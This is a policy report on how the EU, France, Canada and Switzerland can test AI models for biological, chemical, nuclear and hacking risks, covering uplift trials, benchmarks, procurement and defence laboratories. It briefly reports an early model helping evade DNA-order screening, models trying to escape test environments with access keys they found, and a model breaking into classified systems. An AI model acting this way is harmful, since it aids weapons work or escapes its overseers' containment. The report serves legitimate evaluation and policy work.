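A team with its tests ready can work quickly. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. In one test, it asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every one, and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio, a small civilian group, got a safeguard repaired in about three weeks without using secret information, but it needed OpenAI to give it access.

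### What a fully public test leaves out

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and others on hacking. Its developers removed sensitive information and material covered by American export controls before publishing it. The remaining questions test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, which is why the name includes the word "proxy".

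Because of the screening, an institute can download the questions, share them with a university and publish its results without asking permission. But the screening also removed the questions that would best distinguish a model with textbook knowledge from one that can solve the hard problems in weapons work, so both could get the same high score.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP. They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz, and suggest that this may be because WMDP was mainly meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. WMDP also became too easy very quickly. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. WMDP may still be worth running on a small domestic model, or on one whose developer claims to have removed dangerous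 knowledge.

### From test scores to laboratory work

The commentary in AI Frontiers treats a VCT score as a reasonable stand-in for useful skill in virology. Whether a novice could draw on that skill is a separate question, which researchers have tested on screen and in the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, only ten people did the written tests, each working through many questions over two months. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models.

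In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect on laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

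Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage). People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

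*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that at least part of this result came from the models' bad advice rather than from a lack of hands-on skill, which some see as the main barrier. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 ended up using a wrong combination. Another four chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given bad advice on a step that needed no manual skill, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

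A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but that is a prediction. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, which writes the tests, so the same analysis from an outside group would be useful.

Reflection AI's report shows that a model can outscore experts on a test while novices using it still do poorly. Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on VCT-v2's text questions. The company then gave ten people without a science background five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a known pandemic virus with Beam's help. Nine scored zero, as did eight of another ten who used Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives a novice material uplift, which is more than the trial can support. The trial had no internet-only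 group, so it could compare the two models but could not measure uplift. The marking scheme also can't detect small amounts of help if nearly everyone scores zero.

Good trials with people take a lot of labour. The laboratory trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, which would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everybody had attended every session. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, paid for it and planned for a board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results before publication. Paper exercises take less labour, but Gupta and colleagues still had to invite more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and employed 67 specialists to grade the plans. A technical grader could qualify with an advanced doctorate in a relevant field, so a country with good universities could find many of these people at home, but it would struggle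 to repeat the exercise for every new model. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months.

### Hacking tests

The standard public test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, which began as a contest for human hackers. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a practice system. The model has to find a weakness and break in to read the flag. It then submits the string, and a program checks whether it matches.

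Hacking challenges give the tester an answer key at almost no cost. No one has to grade written answers, and a model that only claims to have broken in fails. But each challenge is a puzzle with a known solution, usually on a single system, so it tests an isolated skill rather than a whole attack.

Many of the public challenges are now too easy for strong models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said his firm had found public hacking tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. With extra training and help from human experts, Armadin's AI agents had passed all of them within four weeks. Slater sells an alternative to those tests, so he has a reason to dismiss them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gave a similar warning about AI tests in general, saying that tests expected to stay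 hard for years become too easy within months. Newer public tests still have some use, as ExploitBench did in the July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3.

Several companies are building harder tests. In late June, Irregular, a testing firm that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released one that checks whether a model can run its own code on a remote computer, gain more control than it should have and reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI have been working on similar tests.

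A state that wants a private version needs experienced attackers to design the route through the network, engineers to build it, and a lot of computing time to run the models. It also has to keep the models contained. Slater described models trying to escape the test environment with access keys they had found, and the British institute has had worse trouble of this kind.

Public figures on the cost are scarce. At the British institute's top salary, a team of ten would cost about £1.45 million a year in pay alone, though ten is only a guess at the size needed. The cost also recurs, because even a secret test that models can't memorise can become too easy as new models get better at hacking. Slater recommends recording how much time and money a break-in takes. This can keep a test useful for longer, because it can still show a difference between two models that have both learned to break in.

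### How much open work can supply, and for how long

Public work in virology provides a good answer key and most of the specialists. Any country with several university virology departments could write questions like those in the VCT, and many have laboratories suitable for work with harmless substitutes. Public work is weaker on the threat model, because civilian experts can choose which diseases to worry about, as they did for SecureBio's companion test on human pathogens, but lack intelligence on particular attackers.

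A middle power can get nearly everything it needs to start testing AI models' hacking skill on the open market, except knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. Keeping the tests realistic and difficult enough is harder and takes a permanent team.

A test can stop being useful for one purpose and remain useful for another. Models had already outscored the experts on the VCT by the day it was released, so it was never much use for warning that they were catching up. It still measures progress, since the best score leaves room for improvement. On the companion test on human pathogens, all 13 downloadable models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score of 31%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other, so the test is already poor at ranking the leaders. WMDP was useful for testing the strongest models for about a year, and many hacking tests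 have lasted only months.

Old tests remain useful for models that nobody has checked. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether Mistral, the leading French developer, had tested its models for biological risk. A French institute with the VCT questions and some computing time could have run a first test itself. A low score would have been fairly reassuring, but the institute would have needed a trial with people to interpret a high one.

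## The European Commission's purchase of outside expertise

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has legal powers over AI developers that the American and British institutes lack, but it has no weapons laboratory or signals intelligence agency. Its AI Office, which it set up in 2024 to enforce the EU's AI Act, has hired outside groups through a public tender. A middle power could copy most of this arrangement.

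### The AI Act and the six lots

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites three articles of the law. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

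Before August the Commission relied on AI companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in the spring, but Anthropic turned down a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission can now demand access to a model, but it still needs specialists to judge the model's answers.

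The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the tender at €9.08 million. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an adviser on EU procurement, breaks the sum down by lot.

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
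| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

These are budgets, and the amounts in the signed contracts may differ. The procurement site licitatia.ro gives a slightly higher total of €9.33 million in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). With either total, if all six contracts last three years, the tender costs about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of what the British institute receives.

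Contractors for the first five lots have the same tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a threat model (the Commission calls it a risk model) and scenarios based on it. They then propose thresholds at which a model's abilities become a serious concern. In biology, for example, a scenario might involve a student who gets stuck on a laboratory procedure, and the threshold might be a certain improvement in such students' results when they use the model. The contractors fit existing tests into this framework and write new ones that are private to the Commission. Private tests matter more to a regulator than to an institute that companies help voluntarily, because a company facing a fine has a strong reason to prepare its model for any test it can see.

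The contractors also write a standard procedure and a report template so that officials can compare results for different models. They brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

### The group that won the CBRN lot

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, leads the winning group. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists two partners: SecureBio, the American nonprofit behind the VCT, and SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI, a British research centre that helps with threat models; Nemesys Insights, which contributes knowledge of CBRN threats; and Equistamp, which builds the tests as software. The last two appear to be American companies, which would make SaferAI the only one of the six organisations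 based in the EU.

The tender rules seem to have allowed foreign subcontractors. According to an AI-written summary of the tender that SamuelK relayed, restrictions on an applicant's home country did not apply to subcontractors, although they still had to pass sanctions and exclusion checks.

The work will take three years from early 2026. SecureBio (2026) describes its own share as four jobs:

- adapting existing tests such as the VCT to the Commission's framework
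- writing new tests for biological scenarios that existing ones miss
- checking the quality of tests and measuring how well human experts do on them
- building software that runs the tests in the same way on every model

Biology has a specialist partner and accounts for much of the published detail. For chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, the only named specialist is Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor that also covers biology. The budget has to cover all four fields. The expertise and funding look thin, especially for chemistry.

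### The cyber-offence group

The hacking work has gone to French organisations. In *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, Woollacott (2026) reported in November that Capgemini, a consulting and technology company, would lead a group with the consultancy Wavestone and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Woollacott doesn't give the lot's number, but the tasks match those of the cyber-offence lot.

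Capgemini will model new threats, develop tests, design ways to check whether companies comply, and assess AI models on request. The group's work includes models that find software flaws, write exploits or coordinate large attacks. The announcement came nine months after FAR.AI's and three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the AI Office probably started enforcing the law without tools from this contract.

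The Commission had some expertise of its own by then. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, more than 40 of the AI Office's 140-plus staff work in its AI safety unit, and most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office had also run some of the hacking tests in a 2025 joint exercise with other countries' institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

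SamuelK complained before the bidding closed that EU contracts for AI work usually go to the same consultancies, which understand the paperwork but not the subject. The CBRN award doesn't fit that complaint, but the hacking award fits it somewhat better, since two of the three winners are general consultancies and none of them was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum. However, a large consultancy can hire penetration testers in most European capitals.

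### What the Commission gets and what it keeps

The tender is best at supplying two of the four ingredients of an assessment, specialists and an answer key based on open science. The contractors can also build a reasonable threat model from published attacks and court cases, but not from current intelligence.

The tender pays for fewer facilities. The sixth lot covers software and cloud support, which is enough for written tests and many hacking tests. The CBRN group's announcement doesn't mention a wet laboratory, and a large bench study would use up much of the CBRN budget. At an assumed €15 an hour, the almost 24,000 hours that participants spent in the trial by Hong and colleagues would cost about €360,000, a fifth of that budget, excluding supervisors and materials.

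When the contract ends in about 2029, the Commission should still have the private tests, threat models, thresholds and written procedures, but the people who wrote them will leave for other work. Their successors can rerun an old test, but they may not know why a question counts as dangerous or how to replace it once it becomes too easy for models. A hacking test written in the first year may be of little use by the third.

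The Commission could keep more of this knowledge by pairing its own staff with the contractors, and it is recruiting staff for the AI Office. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The profiles include specialists in CBRN risks and in assessing offensive hacking ability, but also lawyers, paralegals and administrators. Contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, so the office cannot use these posts to hire most of the American and British specialists whose work it is buying.

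Pay may be another obstacle. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, told a conference in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid better, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The Commission also gets advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which helps the AI Office and national authorities with methods and can alert them to risks. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), which has two researchers on the panel, lists cyber offence among the panel's fields but not CBRN weapons as a separate subject. The Commission plans to fund a European evaluation centre, which should start work in 2027 and must cover cybersecurity. In its action plan, the Commission acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and says it is urgent to have some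 of that expertise inside the EU.

### Clearances and defence laboratories

There is no public sign that the AI Office has security-cleared weapons specialists or standing access to member states' defence laboratories. The job notice's requirements include character references but not a security clearance, and the tender notice's summary of the work doesn't mention classified material or national laboratories.

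Some of the office's staff may still have clearances. The Commission has its own system for EU classified information, and staff who need access can get it after vetting by their home country. A clearance would let an official read a secret that a member state chose to share, but under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state can withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A French weapons laboratory might therefore answer a question from its own government but refuse to discuss it with an office that employs citizens of 26 other states.

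The Commission has its own scientists in the Joint Research Centre, whose nuclear laboratories work on safeguards and on tracing smuggled material. They could presumably help with scenarios about acquiring nuclear material, but not with weapon design. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the centre and ENISA already test Chinese models that anyone can download, alongside American and European ones. The two bodies are also setting up a secure platform with cyber ranges. Under the action plan, however, the platform is meant to test how well AI helps defenders, and the Commission will not use it to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

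The private contractors can't fill this gap. Some of their specialists may hold American clearances from earlier jobs, but they couldn't use American secrets in a test for the Commission without the US government's consent. Capgemini's staff might hold French clearances, but they would likewise need the French government's consent to use French secrets.

### Two governments with the same supplier

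SecureBio's European contract is its second large government contract, after an award from CAISI. SaferAI has also worked for more than one government. Find a Tender, the British government's site for larger contracts, lists a small award to SaferAI in October 2025 for a review of risk methods. There was a single bid and no competition "for technical reasons".

The main argument for sharing suppliers is that there are so few. If governments insisted on entirely separate teams, some would probably end up with inexperienced ones. Shared tests also make results comparable. If the Commission and the US government both use the VCT with the same scoring and expert baseline, officials can discuss what a score means without first arguing about how it was produced. SecureBio can also correct a faulty question once for both clients.

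The disadvantage is that both governments may make the same mistake. Some SecureBio researchers think hands-on skill is a weaker barrier to misuse than many experts believe. If thresholds on both sides of the Atlantic came to reflect that view and it turned out to be wrong, officials could easily mistake the governments' agreement for independent confirmation.

American law creates a different risk, because the United States can restrict what its specialists tell foreigners. It also has an interest in the companies that the AI Office regulates. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter describes a Trump administration order threatening tariffs on countries that fine American technology companies. There is no evidence that Washington has interfered with the CBRN contract, but a European case against an American developer could depend on tests by American organisations, at least one of which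 also works for the US government.

Some of the contractors also test models for AI companies, as SecureBio has for OpenAI and Nemesys Insights for Amazon. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system that the AI Office is developing for the outside evaluators that companies use. The criteria would include expertise and whether the company has managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator. The Commission would do well to apply similar criteria to its own contractors and also to check for influence by foreign governments.

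Sharing SecureBio seems reasonable for writing and scoring biological questions, where the main problem is a shortage of experts. Threat models and thresholds involve more judgement, and a second team could review them without having to write hundreds of questions. The Commission might ask European virologists and public health laboratories to do this review.

### What one country would pay

A single country would need almost the same threat models and tests as the whole EU, so its smaller size would save it little money. The estimate below assumes that the country buys the equivalent of the CBRN, hacking and software lots at the EU's budgeted prices, spread over three years, and has a small permanent team to manage the contractors and learn from them.

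| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN contract | €1.8 million over three years | €0.6 million |
| Hacking contract | €2 million over three years | €0.67 million |
| Testing software | €1.08 million over three years | €0.36 million |
| Permanent team | Five people at an assumed €150,000 each, including overheads | €0.75 million |
| Computing and studies with volunteers | A guess | €0.5 million |
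| Total | | About €2.9 million |

British prices suggest that the European budgets are low. The CBRN lot works out at €50,000 a month for six organisations. According to Contracts Finder (2024), another British government site, the UK paid one company £459,000 for nine months' work on hacking tests, or £51,000 a month. The company was Pattern Labs, which is registered in Delaware and now called Irregular. A ten-month contract for capture-the-flag challenges, listed by Contracts Finder (2025), cost £545,000. If the CBRN and hacking contracts cost twice what the EU has budgeted, the yearly total would rise to about €4.2 million.

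Competition might keep the price of hacking tests down. The British institute received 18 bids for a contract in 2025 to supply research and tests on hacking and autonomous AI, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. A small country seeking nuclear or chemical specialists would probably have far fewer to choose from.

Countries could also buy together. Split equally among the EU's 27 members, the CBRN and hacking lots would cost each country about €140,000 over three years. A country buying alone would pay many times more for nearly the same tests. Neither price includes clearances, secure buildings or an answer key on nuclear weapon design.

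## Defence laboratories in France, Canada and Switzerland

The governments of France, Canada and Switzerland already employ the kind of cleared weapons scientists that the European Commission's contractors can't supply. All three countries also have language model developers: Mistral in Paris, Cohere in Toronto, and the two Swiss public universities and national supercomputing centre that built Apertus.

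A government's AI testers can be short of expertise for two reasons. The state may employ nobody with the knowledge, in which case it has to train people, hire them abroad or rely on an ally. Or it may employ the right people in an organisation that the testers can't call on. The second problem should be much cheaper to solve, since the state already pays for the experts' salaries, laboratories and clearances, but someone with authority over both organisations has to decide that they will work together.

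| Field | France | Canada | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Military division of the atomic energy commission (CEA) | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Chemical and biological defence | CBRN centre of the defence procurement agency (DGA) | Suffield Research Centre | Spiez Laboratory |
| Protecting networks | ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency | Cyber Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency CSE | Federal Office for Cyber Security |
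| Breaking into networks | Armed forces and intelligence services | CSE | Armed forces and intelligence service |

Canada and Switzerland lack expertise only in nuclear weapon design. Canada contributed to the American bomb project in the Second World War but never built its own weapon. Switzerland studied building one for decades and gave up the idea in 1988. Neither could write the correct answers for a test on weapon design without help from a nuclear-armed state. All three countries have specialists in the other fields, and the difficulty is arranging for them to test a model.

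### How France put its institute together

France opened its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. LNE (2025), the measurement laboratory that the European Commission has also hired, lists itself and three other members:

- ANSSI
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- PEReN, a government unit of data scientists that helps regulators examine online platforms

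INESIA's four members all existed before it was created. Its mission is to bring together the main national bodies in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, leads INESIA with the economy ministry. An arrangement like this is quick to set up, but its members keep their old duties and their own chains of command.

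INESIA's four members are strong on measurement. LNE has tested AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. ANSSI contributes people who test the security of real networks. None of the four specialises in weapons or biology, and neither the CEA's military division nor the DGA's centre for chemical and biological protection is a member. To check whether a Mistral model gave correct advice about a nerve agent, INESIA would have to consult experts outside its membership.

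The SGDSN, which leads INESIA, also chairs C4, a coordination body that deals with cyberattacks. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary hearing in May 2026 that C4's members are ANSSI, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the armed forces' cyber command, the foreign ministry and the DGA (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). The secretariat therefore already holds meetings with the DGA, which employs France's chemical defence scientists. Strubel didn't list the CEA, which employs the nuclear weapon designers, so the secretariat doesn't have the same link to them through C4.

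INESIA's public work includes *What Should Evaluators Prioritise?*, part of a 2026 series of posts by the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together AI institutes. The post covers, among other topics, which decision a test should inform and who will use the result. France also took part in the network's joint test of AI agents, which included cybersecurity, according to the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Shared methods and joint exercises are useful preparation, but they are not a French assessment of how much a particular model could help a weapon-maker.

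The four members have worked before with AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency. ANSSI led a risk analysis of AI and cybersecurity with Inria, LNE, PEReN, AMIAD and the data protection authority. The analysis was signed by 19 countries. ANSSI (2025) then based a crisis exercise on it, in which AI professionals and security experts practised responding to an attack on an AI system. Both projects dealt with protecting AI from hackers rather than measuring how much AI helps them, but the skills overlap. AMIAD's participation suggests that military staff can join such work when the material isn't secret.

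### ANSSI's other work

ANSSI is the INESIA member best placed to judge hacking risk, but it is very busy. Strubel told the members of parliament that the agency has about 660 staff and dealt with roughly 1,360 incidents a year in both 2024 and 2025. The largest operation took 2,500 person-days, about as much labour as a ten-person team testing AI models would need in a year.

ANSSI's preventive work is also stretched. It can carry out around 50 security audits a year, while the ministries and the roughly 300 operators that France considers vital run thousands of systems. The agency will have to supervise about 20,000 organisations under a European cybersecurity directive, which France had not yet written into law by May.

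Strubel also expects AI to increase the number of attacks significantly, because it makes software flaws easier to find and exploit. ANSSI will have to deal with the consequences, so it has a good reason to want models tested, but the people who could test them will also have more emergencies to handle. INESIA didn't come up at the hearing.

ANSSI's role is purely defensive. France also has offensive hacking capabilities, but the government deliberately placed them elsewhere when it created the agency in 2009, and Strubel believes this separation has helped others trust it. INESIA therefore gets auditors and incident responders rather than the people who run French operations against foreign networks. That should be enough for most tests, because auditors also break into systems and responders see what criminals and foreign states do. They are less able to judge whether a model would save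 time for an experienced intelligence service.

Since 2014, ANSSI has approved private firms to carry out security audits to its standards, which lets its own auditors concentrate on the most sensitive systems, such as those of nuclear power stations. It could do the same for AI models by having approved firms run the routine hacking tests while its own staff design the difficult ones and check the results.

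### Canada's institute and its partners

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) has very different partners from its American counterpart, which uses the same abbreviation. Canada's industry ministry leads the institute, and the National Research Council, the government's civilian research body, carries out projects for it. The research organisation CIFAR funds academics in Canada and abroad.

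The Canadian institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. That is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, not far below the American institute's budget. The American institute makes up for its small budget by chairing a taskforce of weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, but the Canadian briefing describes nothing similar.

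The ministry reported 13 government-directed projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and the development of tests. Academic grants funded work on subjects such as misinformation, fake evidence in the courts and bias against dialects. The ministry named Cohere and the British institute as partners, but no defence or intelligence body. The published examples have little to do with weapons, but the ministry didn't describe all 13 projects, so Suffield or CSE may have helped with one of them.

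Canada's defence research agency has a centre at Suffield, Alberta, that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons. An independent body, the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee (BCDRC), reviews such work to make sure it is purely defensive. BCDRC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has sections on Suffield, a second defence research centre at Valcartier, military intelligence, and the armed forces' directorate for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. An official who needs a chemist to grade a model's answers could use the report to decide where to look first.

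*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by staff at the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, advises evaluators not to publish question sets on CBRN weapons or hacking. Evaluators could share these sets with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the questions were written and checked, perhaps with some artificial examples. The staff also consider other members of the international network suitable recipients of findings on how to get past a model's safeguards.

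These rules would help the Canadian institute borrow a test from London or Paris. The institute would still need someone to check whether the answer key was right and to grade answers that the key didn't anticipate, and Suffield's scientists could do both.

### New money without a security mandate

In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute and pay for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government also promised to work with leading AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI, but didn't say which organisation would judge those threats. Under its plans for joint work with the police and intelligence agencies, the agencies would help to develop and use Canadian AI technology for tasks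 such as fraud prevention and cyber defence.

The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026), a collection of short expert essays, opens with the complaint that the strategy is silent on security and military considerations. That is a little unfair, given the strategy's promise about national security threats, but the criticism is stronger on responsibility and funding. Balkan Devlen, one of the contributors, argues that the government should have named the gravest risks, including misuse such as AI-enabled bioweapons, as security interests and given them a mandate and a budget. Devlen also argues that Canada can't ignore the most advanced AI just because it won't build it, and that not building it makes influencing the rules early more urgent.

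Canada's hackers, unlike France's, mostly work in one agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). CSE is responsible for foreign signals intelligence, cybersecurity and cyber operations abroad, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Canada Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, so it has both defenders and attackers. It also has access to Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models that worry governments most. Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the AI minister confirmed in early June that CSE's Cyber Centre had joined Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic lets selected governments and companies use Mythos to find weaknesses before such tools become widely available.

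Three weeks later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said it would assess new AI capabilities that could strengthen the country's defences. It didn't mention the institute. There is no public sign that the institute's staff can use the Cyber Centre's access to Mythos or see what the centre has learned. Using a model to look for flaws in one's own network gives a good sense of the model's strengths. An assessment would also have to measure how much human help the model needs and compare the model with other tools. The institute's researchers know how to design that kind of study.

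Access of this kind can also disappear quickly. Ten days after President Trump signed the June executive order on testing AI models, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The Cyber Centre still described itself as a Glasswing participant on 24 June, so it may have kept the earlier version of Mythos.

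Cohere, a Canadian company, is a safer subject for Canadian testers because foreign governments cannot withdraw access to it as easily. It has agreements with both the Canadian and British institutes. The British institute could probably give it a better-informed view of hacking risk at present because its staff work with Britain's signals intelligence agency, even though Canada has its own such agency, CSE.

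### What the Five Eyes warning reveals

The clearest sign that CSE discusses advanced AI with its allies is a joint statement that the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued on 22 June. The heads of the national cyber security centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand signed it, as did one official each from the NSA and CISA in the United States. All four centres belong to signals intelligence agencies.

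The agencies expect the most advanced models to exceed what industry anticipates and to change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave company leaders conventional advice, which was to connect fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, replace old equipment, control who has access and rehearse their response to an attack.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' joint forecast of what AI models will soon be able to do suggests that they have exchanged information on the subject. They describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and stress that they share information on cyber threats. But they name no model, report no test result and don't mention testing AI models together, and none of the AI institutes signed the forecast. It could rest on shared tests, on briefings from AI companies or on one country's assessment that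 the others accepted.

At least one signatory's agency had more specific information than the joint warning contains. On 11 June the American senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, an AI tool had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. On 23 June, the day after the warning, an American official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The NSA declined to comment. It is not publicly known whether the agency had told Canada or the other partners.

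Such a result would be hard to share even among close allies, because the full report would reveal where American networks are vulnerable. But a partner doesn't need that much detail to test its own models. It would help CSE to know how much guidance Mythos needed and what sort of flaw it found most easily, and the NSA could probably explain both without naming a system.

In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI safety (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They agreed to improve how they share information about AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and recommitted their AI institutes to working together. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

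This links the civilian institutes' cooperation to the intelligence partnership, which the June warning didn't do. It may also oblige Canada to ensure that some of its institute's staff have security clearance and a secure place to read classified material, because a sensitive British report sent through Five Eyes channels would normally arrive at CSE or another cleared agency. "Explore" commits the governments to little, and they announced no dates or budget. If a Canadian tester did spend six months with the British hacking team, though, Canada would gain experience that it couldn't get from a written report.

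### Spiez Laboratory and Apertus

Switzerland has no nuclear weapons and doesn't belong to the Five Eyes, but Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against CBRN threats, gives it unusual strength in chemistry. The laboratory analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which requires laboratories to pass regular proficiency tests for this work. Spiez's chemists can recognise chemical warfare agents in real samples and the traces they leave as they break down, so they would quickly spot many errors in a model's answer that an AI engineer would miss.

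The Spiez laboratory has already had some influence on how AI developers think about weapons. It runs a conference series on how new technology affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In 2021 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that designs drugs with AI, to speak about possible misuse. To prepare, the company's researchers ran an experiment on their own software. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with a Spiez scientist as a co-author, they reported that the software had taken under six hours to propose tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, none of which they made.

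The experiment is a useful precedent because the company examined a danger it had overlooked after people who understood chemical weapons asked the right question. Spiez didn't need legal power over the company to bring this about. The comparison has limits, since a program that designs molecules is very different from a language model, and predicting a poison is far from producing a weapon.

The Apertus model would be easy for the laboratory to examine. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Anyone can download it, and the developers published the training data or the means to reconstruct it. Specialists could therefore search the data for hazardous documents as well as test the model. They can't search the training data of Mistral's or Cohere's models unless the companies cooperate.

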